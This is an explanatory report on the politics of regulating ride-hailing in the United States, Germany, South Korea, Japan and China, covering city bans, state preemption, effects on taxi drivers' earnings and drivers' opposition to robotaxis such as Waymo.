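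Penalties did little to slow this. In Philadelphia, inspectors used the app to order rides, then fined the drivers and impounded their cars. Uber promised to cover the drivers' costs and began blocking ride requests from people it linked to the agency. Ten months later, Uber was still operating illegally and had more than 12,000 drivers in the city, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018). The report, written for two workers' rights groups, is openly hostile to the companies but draws on lobbying records and officials' emails. In the rest of Pennsylvania, the state's utilities commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled in 2017 for $3.5 million, or about $29 a violation.

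### Which cities banned it

Wen and colleagues counted 130 ride-hailing bans enacted in 64 places from 2009 to 2019. Some cities sent the companies orders to stop, sued them, or fined and arrested their drivers. Others allowed the service in principle but wrote rules so similar to those for taxis that one or more companies left. The companies objected most to fingerprint checks, which could add four to eight weeks to hiring a driver. Uber's own background check took two to four days but left out some criminal records more than seven years old.

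Paik and colleagues studied whether mayors' security in office explains why some cities banned ride-hailing and others did not. Taxi companies opposed it in every city, so their opposition cannot explain the difference. They argue that a mayor who fears losing the next election has to weigh what thousands of riders want, while a mayor who wins easily can side with a small trade that has spent years building ties with city officials. They measured security in office by the number of terms the mayor had won when Uber arrived.

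Excluding vaguely defined regions left 174 of the 208 markets. Sixty-two of these cities, or 36 percent, banned Uber shortly after it entered. The main regressions cover the 149 cities with complete data. For an average city, each extra term the mayor had won raised the chance of a ban by about 4.4 percentage points. Among otherwise similar cities, bans were an estimated 19 percentage points more common where the mayor had won three or more terms, although the margin of error runs from 1 to 40 points.

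The mayor's security mattered less in large cities and in cities with high unemployment. Under a fourth-term mayor, the model's estimated chance of a ban is 46 percent in a smaller city and 11 percent in a larger one. It is 45 percent where unemployment was low and 18 percent where unemployment was high, perhaps because mayors of high-unemployment cities valued the driving jobs. The interaction terms behind both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a taxi trade of a given total size, bans were also more common where the average company was larger, which fits the old idea that a few big firms organize more easily than many small ones.

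The number of terms a mayor has served is a rough measure of political competition. A mayor may win four times because no serious challenger runs, or because the city is content and its businesses and politicians know each other well. A close-knit city like that might protect its taxis whoever was mayor. Paik and colleagues had no experiment that could separate these explanations. They also recorded only each city's first response, and many cities later reached agreements with the companies. Still, the finding helps explain why taxi owners, who wanted protection everywhere, got it only in some cities. They were more likely to get it where the people who would lose from it had less power to punish the mayor.

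### Texas, from entry to preemption

UberX and Lyft began operating illegally in Austin and Houston in the first half of 2014. Both cities legalized the service by that autumn, but on terms the companies disliked. Houston required fingerprint checks, and Lyft left the city in November 2014. Uber called the requirement onerous and threatened to leave too, but stayed.

Austin's first ride-hailing rules were temporary, and the fight was over what would replace them. According to Borkholder and colleagues, Uber targeted Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council's transport committee. It asked riders to call her office and added a "Kitchen" option to the app that offered a horse and buggy. The council still voted in December 2015 to require fingerprints from ride-hailing drivers, as it already did from taxi drivers. Uber and Lyft then spent $8.6 million on a campaign to overturn the rule in a public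 vote. On 7 May 2016, as Planetizen reports, 56 percent of voters sided with the council, and within two days both companies had shut down in the city.

Several smaller services moved in and agreed to fingerprint their drivers. One of them, the nonprofit RideAustin, was soon providing tens of thousands of rides a week. Its success shows that ride-hailing could work under the rule, even if recruiting drivers was slower.

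The companies turned to the Texas legislature. Uber had 26 lobbyists working on the bill in 2017, and the two companies together spent between $1.2 million and $2.3 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of that year, much less than they had spent on the vote they lost in Austin. The mayor of Austin and officials from Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio spoke against the bill or sent people to do so. More than two-thirds of each chamber voted for it, which allowed it to take effect immediately.

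Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100 on 29 May 2017. He argued that a patchwork of city rules was driving businesses out of the state (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies*, 2017). The law replaced ordinances in about 20 cities. It requires a company to hold a state permit, pay $5,000 a year and run annual criminal background checks, but it does not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft were back in Austin the day Abbott signed it.

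The Texas Tribune reports that RideAustin provided 59,000 rides in the week before Uber and Lyft returned and 22,000 in the week beginning 4 June. Fare, a ride-hailing app based in Phoenix, announced on 5 June that it was leaving Austin because it had lost too much business. A majority of Austin's voters had backed the stricter rule a year earlier. The episode suggests that public support for a safety rule does not bring customers to the firms that follow it, although the voters and riders may have been different people and the returning companies were offering discounts.

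### Moving the decision to state capitals

Texas acted later than most states. Maarit Moran's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (Texas A&M Transportation Institute, 2017) counted 37 states in May 2017 with laws that removed some or all of cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 by January 2018. Local bans nearly stopped spreading at about the same time. Wen and colleagues, building on an earlier count by Paik and colleagues, found 64 cities with bans by 2019, only two more than Paik and colleagues had found by the end of 2015.

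The companies argued publicly for state law on the grounds that drivers cross city lines and cannot follow different rules in each suburb. The inconvenience was real. One rider told The Texas Tribune that while Uber was out of Austin, he could take a ride from Georgetown into the city but not back. It is less clear that local rules held back the industry as a whole, since ride-hailing companies were complying with them in dozens of Texas cities, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute.

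Lobbying state legislatures had other advantages. Taxi companies, their drivers and groups for disabled passengers had long dealt with city councils, but few of them had the same access to state legislators, who also knew less about the trade. A single state law could override unfavorable rules in dozens of cities. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, and emails show that it wrote or helped to write the first drafts of the bills in Oregon and Ohio. A deal with car insurers in March 2015 settled who would cover a driver at each stage of a trip, which removed the insurers as likely opponents.

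The companies also wanted a rule that drivers were not their employees, which only a state could give them. Borkholder and colleagues cite experts who estimate that employing the drivers would have added about 30 percent to operating costs. In 2015 Alaska's labour department told Uber that it had to pay into workers' compensation as an employer. Two years later the state legislature declared that drivers were not employees. By 2018, 25 states had laws under which drivers were not employees or were presumed not to be.

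Most of these laws left the taxi rules as they were. Cities could still set taxi fares, limit the number of cabs and require special equipment. These rules had once kept competitors out, but now they restricted only taxis, while ride-hailing companies changed their prices by the minute. Michigan was an exception and applied a single set of rules to all hired cars. Washington, D.C., and Fort Worth dropped many of their requirements for taxis.

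Ride-hailing companies sometimes defeated local limits without state preemption. In March 2014 Seattle limited each company to 150 drivers on the road at a time. The companies spent more than $1.5 million collecting signatures for a referendum, and before the vote the city agreed to lift the limit and to issue 200 more taxi licences over four years. Washington State's legislature passed only a narrow law on insurance and workers' compensation, and a bill to override local rules died in its senate in 2017. Seattle did not bring back the cap, but it used the regulatory power it had kept to give drivers a right to bargain collectively, which Uber challenged in court.

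### Riders as lobbyists

People inside Uber called the strategy of turning customers into advocates "Travis' law", after the company's founder, Travis Kalanick. He believed that people who had tried the service would defend "its right to exist" wherever politicians had to listen to them. In January 2016 the commissioners of Miami-Dade County, in Florida, were choosing between a stricter plan, which would put taxis and ride-hailing on a similar footing, and one closer to what Uber wanted. Uber emailed every rider in the area a link for writing to their own commissioner, under the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade". Each message also went to the chairman, who had backed the stricter plan and then withdrew it.

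Wen and colleagues tested how well such campaigns worked, using state laws from 2012 to 2019. For each state, they recorded the years in which the companies asked riders to sign a petition to the state government, when the state first legalized ride-hailing, and how strict its rules were. They measured strictness by counting how many of four requirements the state imposed: more insurance than the companies had agreed to with insurers, fingerprint checks, an extra driver's licence, and regular third-party vehicle inspections.

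States where ride-hailing companies had mobilized riders were more than four times as likely to legalize the service in a given year, and their user-protection rules were about 75 percent stricter. A rise of one standard deviation in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists was associated with an almost 50 percent higher chance of legalization, but with rules about 20 percent less strict.

The 75 percent is small in absolute terms. By 2019, ten states required the extra insurance, five required fingerprints, ten required the extra licence and fourteen required the inspections. That makes 39 requirements among 49 states, an average of less than one per state. Mobilizing riders therefore added something like half a requirement per state, a small burden for companies whose service was otherwise illegal.

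Wen and colleagues suggest that riders wanted the service to be both legal and safe, and that a campaign made legislators pay attention to both wishes. The link between campaigns and stricter rules was stronger where control of the legislature was close. It appeared only in the campaigns, about half of the total, that let riders edit the message before sending it. The researchers could not read the messages, so they do not know whether riders asked for more protection.

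The companies chose where to mobilize riders, probably where they faced the most resistance, and that resistance could produce strict rules by itself. To address this, Wen and colleagues predicted rider campaigns from protests by Airbnb hosts in the same state, reasoning that those protests should not directly affect ride-hailing law. But a legislature that distrusts one app may well distrust another, and the researchers make no causal claim. The number of petition signatures also had no measurable effect, which is odd if pressure from riders moved legislators. The companies seem to have lost interest in rider campaigns, which peaked in 2015 and then became rare, while the number of company lobbyists kept growing.

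### What happened to taxi drivers

The best-known estimate of Uber's effect on taxi drivers' earnings comes from *Drivers of disruption* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), which compared cities that Uber had entered with those it had not yet reached, before and after it arrived. Earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to the cities without Uber, but the paper found no significant change in drivers' labour supply. Bus, tractor and truck drivers, who did not compete with Uber, had no such fall in earnings. The Oxford Martin School (2017), describing an earlier version of the work, says the fall was among salaried drivers, while the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50 percent.

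In 2010 the American taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 salaried drivers and roughly 163,000 self-employed ones. The self-employed are harder to study because Uber drivers and longtime cab drivers look the same in survey data. A rise in their number may therefore hide losses among the original drivers.

Daniels (2023) used payroll records from 2008 to 2019 in a preliminary draft, *Spillover Effects of The Gig Economy*, and found that taxi industry employment fell by 8.7 percent after Uber arrived. Hiring fell by almost 14 percent, but drivers did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate, which suggests that taxi firms shrank mainly by not replacing drivers who left. Daniels estimates with the same method that Uber raised total employment by 5.5 percent, or 4.8 million jobs, with gains even in manufacturing and utilities. That is hard to believe, and a likelier explanation is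 that Uber entered places whose economies were already growing. If so, the 8.7 percent figure may understate the loss of taxi jobs due to Uber, because the same growth should have raised taxi employment too.

In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow individual drivers, which avoided mixing old drivers with new ones. They took everyone who reported self-employed earnings from taxi or limousine driving in both 2009 and 2010, before ride-hailing spread, and tracked them to the mid-2010s. They split these drivers roughly in half, at $12,000 a year in net earnings. They also distinguished cities that capped the number of taxis from those that did not, and treated New York separately.

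The table shows the effects their estimates imply four years after Uber entered a city, compared with a city it had not entered. Amounts are in 2015 dollars.

| | No cap on taxis | Cap, outside New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings, low earners | −$640 | About zero | +$920 |
| Yearly earnings, high earners | −$1,200 | −$410 | +$920 |
| Chance of leaving the trade in a year, low earners | +6.6 points | +4.4 points | +1.4 points |

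High earners in cities without a cap lost almost 7 percent of their earlier earnings but were no more likely to leave the trade than before. Low earners became 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave, a large increase given that about 16 percent of them left in an average year. Counting income from other jobs hardly changes the pattern, so most drivers did not make up their losses elsewhere.

These losses are smaller than the protests of the time would suggest, partly because the figures are incomplete. They cover only people who kept driving, including any who switched to Uber. They end in 2015, when the country had about 463,000 self-employed drivers; by 2019 it had 1.3 million. They also measure yearly income, so they miss the fall in medallion prices that ruined many owner-drivers. Drivers also seem to have worked more to limit their losses. Using drivers' expenses as a rough guide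 to distance, Abraham and colleagues estimate that those in cities without a cap drove about 80 more miles a week after four years of competition from Uber. Their total earnings still fell, and their earnings per mile fell further.

### Did caps protect the drivers?

Drivers did better in cities that had limited the number of taxis, which could mean that regulation protected them. The difference is statistically clear for low earners. For high earners, it is clear when measured as a percentage of earlier earnings, but in dollars it could easily be due to chance.

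There is no sign that taxi caps protected existing drivers by keeping competitors out after Uber arrived. Each year of Uber's presence raised the rate at which people entered the trade by about 78 percent of its national average in capped cities outside New York, and by about 65 percent in cities without caps, a difference within the margin of error. The caps did not cover the new drivers because they were not driving taxis.

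Earnings held up better in the capped cities even though at least as many new drivers entered, so demand for rides probably grew more there, as one would expect if caps had left many people unable to find a cab. New cars would then have served passengers whom taxis had been turning away, and taken fewer fares from existing drivers. On this account regulation did cause part of the difference, but only because it had already created a shortage, which passengers had endured for decades.

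City size could produce the same result even if the caps had no effect. Twenty of the 29 metropolitan areas with more than two million people capped the number of taxis, but only four of the 51 with between half a million and a million did. Large, dense cities also have more people without cars, more visitors and more passengers who hail cabs on the street. A better test, which Abraham and colleagues do not report, would compare big cities that had caps, such as Chicago and Los Angeles, to big cities that did not, such as Phoenix and Washington, D.C.

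Medallion owners may also have absorbed some of the loss through lower lease payments. In Toronto, the average lease fell by about C$6,000 a year after Uber arrived, several times the loss found in tax records for American drivers. If leases fell in the same way in American cities with medallions, owners there bore much of the cost, and the caps unintentionally helped lease drivers. Drivers in cities without caps had no medallion owners to share the loss with.

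New York is the one place where regulation clearly reached the newcomers. Ride-hailing drivers there had to take a 24-hour course, pass an exam, a drug test and a medical, give their fingerprints, and have commercial licences for their cars. Entry into the trade rose more slowly than in other cities that capped taxi numbers, and existing drivers' earnings rose slightly. But New York is a single city, its taxis also kept their street-hail trade, and the estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened there in those years. The evidence is therefore at best suggestive that licensing ride-hailing protected existing drivers, but fairly good that capping taxi numbers did not keep ride-hailing out.

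### One group of drivers for another

Every Uber ride in these studies had a driver. Ride-hailing shifted fares from taxi drivers to other people, who were more often young, female and American-born. Of those who started in 2016, three-quarters also had a wage or salary during the year. The number of people driving for a living or for extra money rose more than sixfold between 2013 and 2019. Many earned little from it, and the average new driver in 2016 made $2,110 after expenses.

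A taxi driver who lost passengers could therefore start driving for a ride-hailing company, with the same skills and often at little cost. Ride-hailing also provided work for people from other trades. Abraham and colleagues estimate that, four years after Uber arrived, losing a job raised a person's chance of starting to drive by an amount equal to 79 percent of the average entry rate, compared with 29 percent for other kinds of self-employment. AI that does the work itself offers no such second job in the same trade, so the losses of $600 to $1,200 a year are a poor guide to what workers replaced by AI would lose, and are probably too low.

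The politics would also differ for a company whose product needs no driver. Ride-hailing companies could promise a mayor cheaper rides for voters and paid work for the unemployed, and cities with high unemployment were less likely to ban them. A company without drivers can promise only the cheaper rides.

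## Countries where taxi trades held back ride-hailing

American taxi companies opposed ride-hailing almost everywhere, and they nearly always lost. In Germany, South Korea and Japan, taxi trades with similar complaints kept private drivers from selling rides in their own cars. Japan's taxi companies eventually took over ride-hailing.

### Thelen's three-country comparison

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen's *Regulating Uber* (2018) compares the United States with Germany, where courts banned Uber's unlicensed drivers, and Sweden, which kept Uber but made it follow taxi rules. Thelen argues that the outcomes differed because Uber broke different rules in each country, so the taxi companies found different allies. Strict older rules cannot explain the difference, because both American and German cities had limited the number of taxis. Good public transport cannot explain it either, since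 Sweden's did not keep Uber out, and neither can party politics, since the main parties within each country mostly agreed.

| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | City councils and state legislatures | Courts, with national taxi associations coordinating | National government |
| Taxi companies' allies | Unions in some cities | Transport authorities and both main parties | Tax authorities and unions |
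| Dominant framing | Consumer choice against a taxi monopoly | Orderly public transport against a lawbreaker | Everyone paying a fair share of tax |
| Result | Unlicensed drivers legal | Unlicensed drivers banned | Licensed drivers only, under adjusted taxi rules |

Sweden abolished its limits on taxi numbers in 1990 and let companies compete on price, so Uber could start there as one more taxi brand. The dispute was about tax. Taxi meters recorded drivers' earnings, but Uber collected fares through its app and paid drivers from the Netherlands, which left the Swedish tax agency with no record. Drivers typically set their meters to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however long the trip was. In 2016 Uber withdrew UberPop, its European service with unlicensed drivers, while its licensed drivers kept working.

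Thelen supports this account with interviews and 631 newspaper articles published up to June 2016. Taxi companies or their associations appear in 58 percent of the German articles and 23 percent of the American ones. Tax authorities appear in 28 percent of the Swedish articles but are not among the five most mentioned groups in the other countries. The counts show who took part in each dispute but are weaker evidence of what decided it. For example, German newspapers may have called Uber a lawbreaker because courts had already ruled against it.

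### Germany: a ban with a way around it

Uber launched a limousine service in Berlin in January 2013 and was offering UberPop by April 2014. Taxi companies sued at once. When Uber reached Hamburg in July, an injunction followed within days. German taxis already had their own booking app, Taxi Deutschland, and in September a court granted it a nationwide injunction. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

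Uber had some hope of help from the European Union, whose executive, the European Commission, had said outright bans should be a last resort. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber provides a transport service, so it has to follow each country's transport rules. The ruling came more than two years after the German ban and removed the most obvious way of overturning it at the EU level.

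Uber expanded again in Germany by sending its bookings to licensed hire-car firms, contrary to Thelen's conclusion that it had basically given up on the country. German law treats hire cars as a separate trade from taxis, and two rules are meant to keep them apart. Unlike a taxi, which may take orders on the road, a hire car may carry out only orders that reach the firm's base. It must also return there after each trip unless a new order has come in.

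Taxi companies have spent years trying to get these rules enforced. A ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, did not stop UberX, the hire-car service, because the case concerned a different Uber product. By then, the trade magazine Taxi Times reported, a separate suit against UberX in Munich had been delayed for three years. When a Frankfurt court later barred Uber from passing ride requests to hire-car firms, Taxi Deutschland had to deposit €150,000 before it could enforce the ban. Uber had asked for a deposit of €10 million, which according to Taxi Times Taxi Deutschland could never have raised.

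German courts were still enforcing the rules in 2026. osna.fm's *Court Rules Rental Cars Must Return to Base After Rides* (2026) reports that in June the Federal Court of Justice upheld the duty to return to base in a case brought by Cologne's taxi cooperative. In August a Bavarian court let officials immediately revoke the permits for eight cars whose owner took orders through Uber. The decision, VGH München's *Widerruf der Genehmigung für den Verkehr mit Mietwagen* (2026), cites 50 breaches of the return rule in 175 trips on one day. It also holds that an order sent automatically to the driver has not reached the base, even if an employee switches on the forwarding equipment there each morning. On a strict reading, this makes ordinary app dispatch illegal for hire cars.

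A 2021 reform of the passenger transport law kept the return rule and allowed local authorities to set minimum fares for hire cars. Heidelberg was the first major city to do so, according to Carter's *Ubers to get more expensive in Heidelberg as city introduces minimum fares*. App rides there had been about 35 percent cheaper than taxis. The city's minimum allows them to be at most 7.5 percent cheaper, which implies a price rise of over 40 percent. Cologne followed in June 2026 and Munich in July. A five-kilometre taxi ride in Munich costs €19.40, and the apps had been charging about 40 percent less than taxis on average. onvista's *Gericht kippt Münchner Mindestpreise für Uber und Co* (2026) reports that a court provisionally exempted five firms from Munich's minimum in October. The court objected that the city had also set prices for trips beyond its boundaries, so Munich may be able to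 fix the problem by redrafting the order.

In Berlin, enforcement seems to have had an effect even without minimum fares. According to Kapek's *Mindestentgelte für Mietwagen* (2026), the city government's answer to a member of its parliament, the number of licensed hire cars has fallen markedly in two years, while applications for taxi licences have jumped. Some of the hire-car business has moved just outside the city, where Berlin does not issue the permits.

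Germany's barrier against unlicensed drivers has held for twelve years, but it did not stop cheap rides booked by app. In an interview with Rittelmeyer (2026), *Taxi und Mietwagen gehören zusammen*, the mobility researcher Andreas Knie says he wants the taxi and hire-car trades merged. Even a transport association that defends the taxi's special status concedes that passengers can hardly tell the two apart, according to taxi heute's *PBefG-Novelle*.

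### South Korea: a popular service banned after an acquittal

Uber suspended UberX in South Korea after prosecutors charged its local unit in 2014, and in April 2017 a Seoul court ruled that the company had illegally used private cars for business (Fortune, *South Korea Rules That Uber's Low-End Service Is Illegal*, 2017). Uber returned in 2021 with a joint venture called UT, short for Uber Taxi. Its partner was SK Group, the country's second-largest conglomerate, according to Xiong and Qiao's *From Taxi to Didi* (2025).

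The Korean service Tada, launched in October 2018, tried a different legal route. Passengers used an app to call an 11-seat van with a driver, but on paper they were renting the van. The car-sharing firm SoCar supplied the vans, and its subsidiary VCNC ran the service. According to Aju Daily, Tada rapidly became the country's leading ride service. A year after the launch, prosecutors acted on taxi drivers' complaints and charged the heads of both companies with running an illegal taxi business.

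A Seoul court acquitted Tada's executives on 19 February 2020, but later that year parliament passed the bill that taxi drivers wanted. Park Hong-geun, a member of the Democratic Party, had proposed it in October 2019 to tighten the rules on renting vans with 11 to 15 seats, which Tada relied on (Asia Economy's *Relieved by Tada's Not Guilty Verdict*). After the acquittal, Lee reported in *Will the 'Tada Prohibition Act' Lose Momentum Following Tada's Not Guilty Verdict?* that lawmakers might still pass the bill because a general election was approaching and they could not ignore taxi drivers' votes.

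The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals under the old law in June 2023, but the service stayed banned (Daum's *Korea's Tada Basic service remains banned despite court's non-guilty verdict*, 2023), and the ban appears to have remained in force since. Some politicians apologized to Tada after the ruling, although similar bills to protect other trades were still pending in parliament (Asia Economy's *'Tada Not Guilty Confirmed' Shakes Political Circles*).

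### Japan: ride-hailing run by taxi companies

Japanese law allowed only professional drivers to carry passengers for pay, so Uber's usual service never operated there on any significant scale. In February 2018 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in Tokyo that the company would have to work with the taxi industry. Marinova (2018) reports that Uber then formed a partnership on the island of Awaji, and that the taxi company Nihon Kotsu was one of several firms competing to offer taxi-booking services.

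In response to a shortage of taxi drivers, Japan's government announced in December 2023 that it would partly lift its ban on ride-hailing. From 1 April 2024, people with an ordinary driving licence could carry passengers in their own cars in parts of Tokyo, Kyoto and two other areas. They had to work under a taxi company, in zones and time slots set by the state, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Fares were the same as for taxis, and the transport ministry used data from taxi apps to find the hours when cabs were scarce (*Ride-Sharing Services Begin in Japan on a Limited Basis*). The ministry also capped the number of cars. In the Keihin area around Yokohama, for example, the limit was 940 cars in the five hours after midnight but only 480 in the late afternoon and early evening, according to Nordot.

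These terms left taxi companies little reason to object. A private driver who works only when passengers cannot find a cab takes few fares from taxis, and the taxi company manages the service. The shortage justified more cars, but the government could add them without allowing independent competitors.

Supporters of a full opening also cited tourism, since Osaka expected many visitors for its 2025 Expo. Toshimitsu Motegi, a senior figure in the governing party, called for one in June 2024. But the government had just put off a decision, and The Japan Times reported strong opposition from some transport ministry officials and from Komeito, the junior party in the governing coalition. Officials have since promised only further study, according to Unseen Japan's *Uber's First Japan Taxi Partnership Will Give (Only) Tourists More Options*. A taxi company is also to manage the cars in a driverless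 pilot that Uber planned for Tokyo in late 2026 (AutoTechInsight).

### China: restrictions and compensation without elections

Chinese taxi drivers could block roads, though they could not vote out a mayor or lobby a parliament. Xiong and Qiao interviewed 339 people in 21 cities, including drivers, officials and managers, to find out why the government listened to the drivers. The drivers' losses showed in the price of a taxi licence, which in Qingdao, a city of over ten million people, fell from 600,000 yuan in 2013 to 300,000 in mid-2015. A labour organization's database lists 1,204 collective actions related to taxi drivers and ride-hailing across the country between 2014 and 2024.

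Local officials in China feared losing their posts if a protest threatened public order. Qingdao's taxi drivers knew this and struck around the time of an international summit in 2018, when officials badly wanted calm. The city negotiated with them and severely limited ride-hailing.

Within China's central government, the economic planning commission favoured the platforms, while the transport ministry wanted to protect taxis. National rules issued in July 2016 legalised ride-hailing but directed platforms to offer "high-quality services and differentiated operations". The vice-minister of transport said this would confine the newcomers to the upper end of the market and spare taxi drivers a sudden shock. The ministry left the details to cities, which let it avoid blame for them.

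Xiong and Qiao examined ride-hailing rules in 252 cities, and all but two restricted the class of car. About half set a minimum purchase price, often 1.2 to 1.3 times that of a taxi. Beijing and Shanghai accepted only drivers with local household registration, which excluded most migrants.

A few cities paid the taxi trade instead. Taiyuan, which wanted investment from the electric-car maker BYD and the ride-hailing company Didi, required all 8,200 of its petrol taxis to be replaced with BYD cars. Each cost 300,000 yuan, and drivers received up to 220,000 in subsidies. Shenzhen, where BYD is based, paid drivers about 1,000 yuan a month and gave taxi companies extra licences if they lowered drivers' fees. The evidence that this helped drivers is thin. Five drivers in Taiyuan told the researchers that orders had picked up. But unlike New York's debt relief, the money came while drivers were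 still resisting the change, and it gave them better cars with which to compete.

### Were the taxi trades strong, or just early?

Thelen's account of Germany suggests that timing mattered a great deal. Injunctions and heavy fines kept drivers away, so even in Munich passengers waited a long time for a car and had little reason to keep using the app. Uber therefore never had enough German riders to pressure politicians through them, as it had done in the United States. Its early failure in South Korea and Japan is consistent with this, since it had little chance to win riders in either country.

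Having many riders may make a ride-hailing service harder to ban outright, but it does not guarantee that the service will win. The best example is Tada, which was South Korea's leading ride service when parliament ended its business, just after a court had found it legal. In China, taxi drivers won restrictions in 2016 even though the platforms already had millions of enthusiastic middle-class users. German cities are now raising prices for people who have used the apps for years.

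Elections can help either riders or taxi drivers. American mayors were less likely to ban Uber when they had a weaker hold on office. In South Korea, the approaching election seems to have helped taxi drivers. The ride-hailing service Tada served only Seoul and nearby cities, while taxi drivers vote all over the country, which may be why the national parliament gave drivers more weight than Tada's riders.

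The level of government that made the decision probably mattered more. American ride-hailing companies that lost in a city could ask the state legislature to overrule it. In Germany, South Korea and Japan, national law already reserved the work for licensed drivers, so a company that lost had no friendlier legislature above to turn to. Taxi trades also had to be strong enough to use that advantage. Germany's, for example, had national associations that could fight in several cities at once. There are too few countries, with too many other differences between them, to say how much each factor contributed.

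## Robotaxis and the drivers who oppose them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Robotaxis threaten Uber and Lyft drivers much as ride-hailing once threatened taxi drivers, and Uber and Lyft drivers have likewise organized and asked governments to keep the new service out. So far they have had more success than American taxi companies did, mainly because a robotaxi company usually needs permission before it can start operating.

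### Who decides whether robotaxis may operate

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator. In June 2026, it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number of cities to 14 in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By then, the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars, from 700 in early 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

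California probably accounts for most of these rides. State figures show 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nationally, robotaxis had less than 1 percent of the ride-hailing market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs projects about 8 percent by 2030.

In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive with nobody at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities can't block either permit, though they can object. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco, although city officials had complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines.

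Arizona requires much less. A company must certify to the state transport department that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails. Texas barred cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017, the same year it overrode their ride-hailing rules. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department.

New York has no equivalent permit. Its traffic law requires a driver with a hand on the wheel and makes exceptions only for approved tests with a licensed person in the car. In New York City, a commercial service would also have to meet the Taxi and Limousine Commission's requirements.

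The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls, but states decide who may drive and which services may carry passengers. Congress could change this by preempting state law. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars, but the Senate never voted on its version. The bill left licensing, insurance and traffic law to the states, so if it had become law, companies and unions would probably have gone to court over whether a rule requiring a person in the car regulates the vehicle or its driver. In November 2026 Waymo was still seeking approval from state lawmakers, so Congress had evidently not settled the matter.

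### Why Waymo cannot enter as Uber did

Uber could start without permission because its drivers' cars were legal on the road, and officials had to catch illegal trips one at a time. In a state that requires a driver, every trip by a driverless car is illegal, and the sensors on its roof make it easy to recognize. The car also belongs to the company, so the police could impound an expensive company asset instead of a driver's used car. A state agency can stop a whole fleet with one order. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. The department accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. Cruise soon withdrew its driverless cars across the country, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

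Robotaxi companies also take much longer to prepare for a new city than Uber did. Waymo began testing in Minneapolis with people at the wheel in November 2025, and its human drivers have been mapping Chicago's streets since February 2026. Neither city had a public service by autumn 2026, which gave opponents time to organize.

Waymo also cannot ask riders to lobby for it in a city where it has none. Rogelberg cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 71 percent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable in a self-driving car, and only about 5 percent had ridden in one. Uber could warn its customers that politicians were about to take away a service they used, but a New Yorker who has never taken a robotaxi does not lose a service they already use when a bill fails.

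Robotaxi companies have the advantage over drivers in cities where they already operate. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported hundreds of thousands of riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa since service began there earlier in the year. It also announced rides to and from San Antonio's airport, which the city's director of airports welcomed. If the history of ride-hailing is a guide, politicians in those cities will find a ban harder to pass each year.

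### Stopping a bill

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalizing commercial robotaxi pilots everywhere in the state except New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. Popa attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to unions, the taxi lobby and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who joined a 2021 hunger strike by taxi drivers seeking relief from medallion debt. Exempting the city spared most of the state's taxi and app drivers for the time being, but it did not satisfy the unions, which presumably expected that a service in Buffalo or Albany would make it harder to defend refusing one in the city later.

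Uber and Waymo have kept lobbying New York state officials, spending more than $15 million in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). An Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to car insurance spent $12.7 million of that, so the total overstates the effort on robotaxis. In September a Waymo-backed group began campaigning for self-driving cars as a road-safety measure. Its supporters include a former commissioner of the state's motor vehicle department (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

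Massachusetts dropped a plan to allow driverless services before legislators saw it. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, discussed the provision with labour leaders in April and May 2026. They told him that it would eliminate union jobs and could spread to trucking and public transport. The economic development bill then omitted the provision, and neither chamber restored it, according to Bennett (2026), in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*. Governor Maura Healey could still revive the idea.

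Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents over 70,000 ride-hailing drivers. The union was certainly involved, but its members voted to form it only that May, as Adame (2026) reports in *'This affects our income'*. An organization that new is unlikely to have persuaded a governor on its own. The fear about trucks and buses suggests that older unions, with members in those trades, supplied much of the pressure. By October, drivers' unions were also testifying against Waymo before a city council committee in Cambridge, near Boston, as Petersen (2026) reports in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*.

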